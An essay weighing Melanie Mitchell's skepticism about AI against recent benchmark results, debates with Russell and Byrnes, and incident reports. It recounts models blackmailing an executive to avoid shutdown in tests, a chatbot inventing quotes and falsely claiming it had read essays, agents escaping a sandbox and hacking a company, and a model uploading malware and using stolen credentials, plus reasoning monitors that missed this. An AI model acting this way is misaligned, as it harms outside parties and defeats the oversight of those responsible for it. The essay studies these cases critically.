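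Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two September scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning from move to move and condenses long histories.

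According to ARC Prize, the second harness adds nothing about the games and only lets the model remember its own thinking, as any human player would. The lower score therefore probably understates ability. OpenAI had complained of this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Constantin (2026), however, credits the higher score to the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies on equal terms. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on it in December with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the original grid puzzles, the winning contest score rose from 24% to 91% in a year.

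The way GPT-6 Astra played is more informative than its score. ARC Prize found that it wrote out the mechanics of each game as logical rules, invented its own shorthand for tracking the state, and used both to plan. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. This looks very much like building a world model of something new, and it came less than six months after Mitchell said that language models could not yet do so. The games are a favourable setting, though, because they are small and follow exact rules, which nobody can write out for situations like a friend's messy romance.

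### Mathematics, ordinary work and the forecasts of 2018

In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The proof deals with the "forced" equations of fluid flow, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, has since proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team thinks both proofs drew on the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, namely finding goals, planning, memory and exploration.

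In her keynote, Mitchell had urged caution about AI in mathematics, quoting other researchers who warn against inferring expert-level reasoning from success on Olympiad problems. They argue that expertise also takes common sense, adaptability and metacognition. That warning applies less to the Navier–Stokes proof, because an open problem has no published answer to memorise and a computer has checked every step. But mathematics suits these systems unusually well, because a proof checker can show whether an attempt has succeeded, and there is no such check for a decision like how to break bad news to a colleague.

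Test scores are a poorer guide to ordinary work. Mitchell argued in the same keynote that they rarely predict what a model can do in the real world, partly because most studies report only accuracy. Few researchers check whether a model gives the same answer twice, or whether it copes with changes that wouldn't alter a person's answer. This consistency matters more in everyday work, where people need a model to be right day after day, than in mathematics, where one correct proof settles a question for good.

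In 2018 Mitchell doubted forecasts such as that of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Whether it has done so depends on the definition of human level. ARC Prize asks for a system that can learn any skill a person can, and as efficiently. GPT-6 Astra came close to that in small games, but Faisal reports that ARC Prize is preparing a fourth test, for tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. By ARC Prize's standard, Mitchell was right to doubt the date. But the best models went from scoring almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3 to beating most people in about six months, so Legg's forecast may turn out to be much closer to the truth than those of the early AI researchers she compared it with.

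Her advice against relying on scale has held up less well. Size clearly helped in the tests by Mondorf and colleagues, where the larger model in each family always did better, often by a factor of about two. But size was not enough by itself. Qwen3-32B scored only 10.5%, while its slightly smaller successor, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 63%. Better training, step-by-step reasoning and software that lets models store and test ideas have also contributed.

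So Mitchell was right that bigger networks and more data would not do everything. But most of these improvements came from refining deep learning, as one of the Slashdot commenters had suggested, rather than from the return to an interdisciplinary science of intelligence that she recommended. They also brought machines closer to having the abilities she said they lacked, since a model that experiments with an unfamiliar game to discover its rules is actively seeking information and learning what causes what.

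## What does the barrier imply about the dangers of AI?

In her 2018 op-ed for The New York Times, Mitchell said the greatest danger was that people would trust AI systems too much and give them too much autonomy without knowing their limits. Others worried about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Mitchell quoted the AI researcher Pedro Domingos, who had written that the real problem with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world".

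Domingos's remark combines two conclusions: that machines without understanding do harm when people rely on them, and that superintelligence is far off, or at least the wrong thing to worry about. The danger of trusting machines too much doesn't make superintelligence any less likely. Today's brittle programs may have much more capable successors, and even those may have gaps that nobody notices.

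### Trusting machines too much

There is good evidence that people trust AI too much. In Narayanan and Mitchell's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that courts have punished many lawyers for filing briefs with citations that chatbots had invented. Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) describes a network that was very accurate at telling harmless skin lesions from malignant ones. A doctor who knew only its accuracy would have had no reason to be suspicious, but the network was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers often appeared in the photographs of malignant lesions.

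People also trust machines because they talk. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, was extremely simple, yet people felt it understood them. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, spent years warning against handing control to such systems, and Mitchell told Riley that his worries are all still relevant.

However, the argument doesn't depend much on humanlike understanding. People also trust human experts too much, and the harm comes from believing that someone or something is more reliable than it is. A machine that fails constantly is fairly safe because nobody relies on it. Narayanan mentions aircraft autopilots, which work so well that pilots can be momentarily confused when they suddenly have to take over. Over-trust may therefore get worse as AI improves, so the danger of over-trust is a poor reason to be relaxed about more capable AI.

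### Would a superintelligent machine have common sense?

Mitchell addressed superintelligence directly in a second op-ed for the same newspaper, *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (October 2019). She was responding to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who had imagined a superintelligent climate system that is given the job of returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and concludes that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero.

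Mitchell objects that such a machine would not be superintelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom and social skills". Anything with general wisdom would know that people who ask for a better climate don't want to die. She adds that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system, in which emotions, desires and a sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest. If machines ever become generally intelligent, she expects them to develop goals as people do, through life in human society, with common sense and values restraining how they pursue those goals.

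She also suspects that the apparent defects of human thought, such as emotion and bias, are part of what makes people generally intelligent. Hofstadter asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not", since people can't use the fast calculations of their neurons to add up a grocery bill. A machine with both human flexibility and a computer's precision may therefore be a myth. Mitchell admits she can't prove this, and Hofstadter's example is now less convincing, since GPT-4 could already write code to do its counting.

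In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell traced overconfidence about AI to four fallacies:

- *Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.* The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.
- *Easy things are easy and hard things are hard.* Machines mastered chess and Go, yet had trouble with things that people do without thinking, such as walking down a crowded pavement.
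- *The lure of wishful mnemonics.* This is the computer scientist Drew McDermott's term for naming parts of a program after mental abilities. He advised a researcher who has called a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it understands.
- *Intelligence is all in the brain.* Mitchell cites research suggesting that thought depends on the body, on emotions and on social life.

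Only Mitchell's point about the brain bears on whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous. She argues that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a "pure rationality" separable from emotion and culture, and that Bostrom is therefore mistaken to imagine a brilliant machine that cares only about paperclips. Her other points are mainly reasons to expect human-level AI later than its makers do.

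But psychology and neuroscience study humans and other animals, and Mitchell's own argument for the barrier is that AI gets its results in unhumanlike ways. If a machine can prove theorems without a body or a childhood, the human mind is a poor guide to what goals it will have. There is less reason to expect humanlike values in a machine whose intelligence is less like ours.

### Knowing what people want without wanting it

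Russell answered a very similar argument in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, also published in October 2019. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist from the 2018 workshop, had said that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing for people. Russell replied that the machine may understand these problems perfectly well. If its best plan harms people, whoever set its goal left out something people value, so the machine has no reason to count the harm against the plan.

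This reply rests on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Russell's example is a self-driving car, which will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver. A machine with no survival instinct could still resist being switched off. It would only need to work out that it can't reach its goal once it is off.

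The thesis is about what is possible, and provides little evidence about what is likely. Russell was writing about machines with a single fixed objective. Developers now train language models on human writing and then on human judgements of their answers, which might give them some of the values that Mitchell expected machines to pick up from society. She was right that capable systems would often grasp what people mean. Few people would now expect a leading model to interpret a request about the climate as a request to wipe out humanity.

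An AI may understand what people mean and still not act on it. Mitchell and Russell had debated AI risk on a Munk Debates podcast, and a comment on the write-up, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, makes this point well. A capable AI may distinguish what people say in an instruction from what they mean, yet have no inclination to correct the goals that training gave it, just as people can learn that their parents hoped they would want something else and still keep their own goals.

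The write-up also suggests that by "intelligent" Russell meant able to achieve a wide range of goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to helpful or friendly. On the podcast, she said it would be wrong to call a machine superintelligent if it used up all the energy in the universe to carry out some simple task. That may be a fair use of the word, but it wouldn't make such a machine any less dangerous.

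Harm on that scale requires competence, but that competence need not be humanlike or exceed ours in every respect. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, yet this does not protect them from us.

### The Munk Debate

Mitchell argued her position to a much larger audience on 22 June 2023, in a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for the motion, and Mitchell and Yann LeCun, another deep learning pioneer, spoke against it. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience supported the motion at the start and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds.

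In *Munk AI debate*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who sides with Bengio and Tegmark, reports that Mitchell and LeCun disagreed with each other almost as much as with their opponents. LeCun thought that human-level AI might arrive within 5 to 20 years, though not through language models, and that researchers would make it safe. Mitchell thought language models and LeCun's research programme would both fail, so she saw no existential risk in the foreseeable future. She added that talk of such a risk was a dangerous distraction from immediate problems such as misinformation and bias.

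Someone can believe in the barrier and still fear AI, as Byrnes does. He agrees with Mitchell that language models are a dead end, but notes that other researchers are working on the missing pieces, including cause and effect, intuitive physics and learning through a body. He thinks nobody should be 99% sure that all of these efforts will fail for the next 30 years. Even a serious danger 30 years away would be worth planning for now, since people plan that far ahead for the climate and their pensions.

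He also answers the charge of distraction. If the chance of extinction is negligible, there is no reason to discuss it, but if it is over 10% in the next 50 years, as he believes, it deserves attention whatever other problems there are. So the charge holds only if the motion is false, which was the question under debate.

Byrnes's main point is that "common sense" covers both knowing what is the case, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and knowing what ought to be done, such as that it is bad to murder your friend and take his stuff. Some sociopaths are good at the factual kind and well aware of the moral kind, but the moral kind doesn't motivate them. Byrnes expects the same of AI unless researchers find a way to prevent it. The example proves that factual common sense can exist without moral motivation, but not that it usually will, and in people it mostly doesn't.

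Byrnes is less convincing on evidence. He takes Mitchell to be demanding a mathematical model, tested against data, before anyone treats extinction as a real possibility. He replies that nobody would wait for such a model if astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching. That is true, but the astronomers can already see the fleet, whereas in 2023 nobody had seen an AI of the kind he feared. The comparison shows that a risk without a model isn't necessarily negligible, but not how large the risk from AI is. His own figure of 10% isn't based on a tested model either.

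### Lying, blackmail and the words for them

Since the debate, chatbots have begun to behave in ways that look much more like the old fears. Mitchell discussed examples in a July 2025 column for *Science*, which a Chinese journal published in translation as *人工智能聊天机器人为何会撒谎* (2025) ("Why AI chatbots lie"). ChatGPT had praised a writer's essays, insisted that it had read every word and quoted sentences that were not in them. In tests by Anthropic, models played "Alex", an AI with the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness at a company that had adopted a new global strategy. From the company's emails, the models learned that the chief executive planned to replace Alex and was having an affair. In almost every test, they threatened him to avoid being shut down.

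Mitchell sees no need to suppose that the models were afraid or ambitious. Training on human text makes them good at playing roles, and that text includes many stories about machines that attack people to save themselves. The testers had also told the model about the affair, and a detail like that in a story usually gets used later. Further training on people's preferences adds a tendency to please, so a model may invent data instead of reporting that it has none.

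This explanation of the behaviour is plausible, and it gives a reason to doubt that a model would blackmail anyone without such heavy hints. But a threatening email does the same damage whether or not its sender is playing a part. Mitchell recognises this, considers the risks serious, and supports the view that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents. She therefore agrees with the people she argues with more about policy than about why models behave this way.

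In March 2026, Mitchell complained to Riley that prominent people describe AI systems as "devious" and "scheming", and that politicians believe them and make policy accordingly. She explained the danger of such descriptions in The Yale Review. People who think of AI as a tool will want to regulate it like a medical device or a car, while those who think of it as an agent that might go rogue will favour more aggressive measures, such as limits on the computing power used in training.

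In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. They compare this research with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes and too readily attributed human traits to the animals.

The dispute intensified after July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) reports that investigators found messages in which the agents recruited one another, assigned tasks and sacrificed themselves for the group. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold this as the rise and fall of three "civilizations". The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down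 a slope". Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety organisation that took part in the investigation, said that the agents weren't human but that it was extremely hard to describe the incident in anything but human terms.

*Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (Goedecke, 2026) defends the humanlike terms on the grounds that they predict behaviour better. People say that Amazon "wants" something without supposing that the company has feelings, and they could talk about AI agents the same way. Anyone who expected humanlike behaviour would have been less surprised by the cooperation and the self-sacrifice. But such behaviour is easy to explain afterwards, and the same approach would also predict boredom or homesickness. Seth's comparison is worse in this respect, because it fits anything an agent might do. Whichever words people choose, they need to check them against what the system does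 when circumstances change.

### When a model misjudged what was real

Anthropic ran checks of this kind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), a report on four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computer. They were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.

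In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password or similar credential, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model's written reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation.

In July, Anthropic largely accepted this reasoning and judged the incidents closer to operational failures, but by September it had changed its mind. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said this of only about 1%.

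The researchers then reran parts of the incident with changes. At one point in the incident, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as before. When a message stated outright that the target was live on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by that route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Anthropic calls the two faults "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

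This incident gives Mitchell's side considerable support. A highly skilled program misjudged its situation in a way that a person who had just dealt with real email companies probably would not have, and it did harm because people had let it work unsupervised for a day or so. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything, so there is no need to call the model devious. The company also admits that it should not have based strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude said, which means that even the experts trusted the model too much.

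People who fear advanced AI can point out that the model did all this without humanlike understanding and without malice. Its competence made the misjudgement dangerous, since a weaker model would have failed to upload anything. They can also say that the model had much of the common sense it needed. Copies of it recognised the evidence, and stronger evidence changed the model's statements far more than its actions. Russell and Byrnes describe a similar gap between knowing something and being moved by it.

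The resemblance is imperfect, because the model mostly stood down once the message was unambiguous. The 79% also doesn't measure what the model "really" believed, since the copies saw one item at a time and had to answer a direct question about it. Anthropic tried to look inside the model and found only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state. All of this is Anthropic's account of its own product, although the company has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate.

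The case does not fit either side's usual picture very well. Mitchell's examples from 2018 were errors that no person would make, but people often explain away evidence after committing to a plan, as Mythos 5 did. Russell's climate machine understands the facts perfectly and pursues the wrong goal, whereas Mythos 5 pursued the goal it was given but was careless with the facts.

Newer models do somewhat better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet. Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the original incidents. New monitors that block dangerous actions as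 they happen caught such behaviour reliably. Others, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's conclusion that nothing was real.
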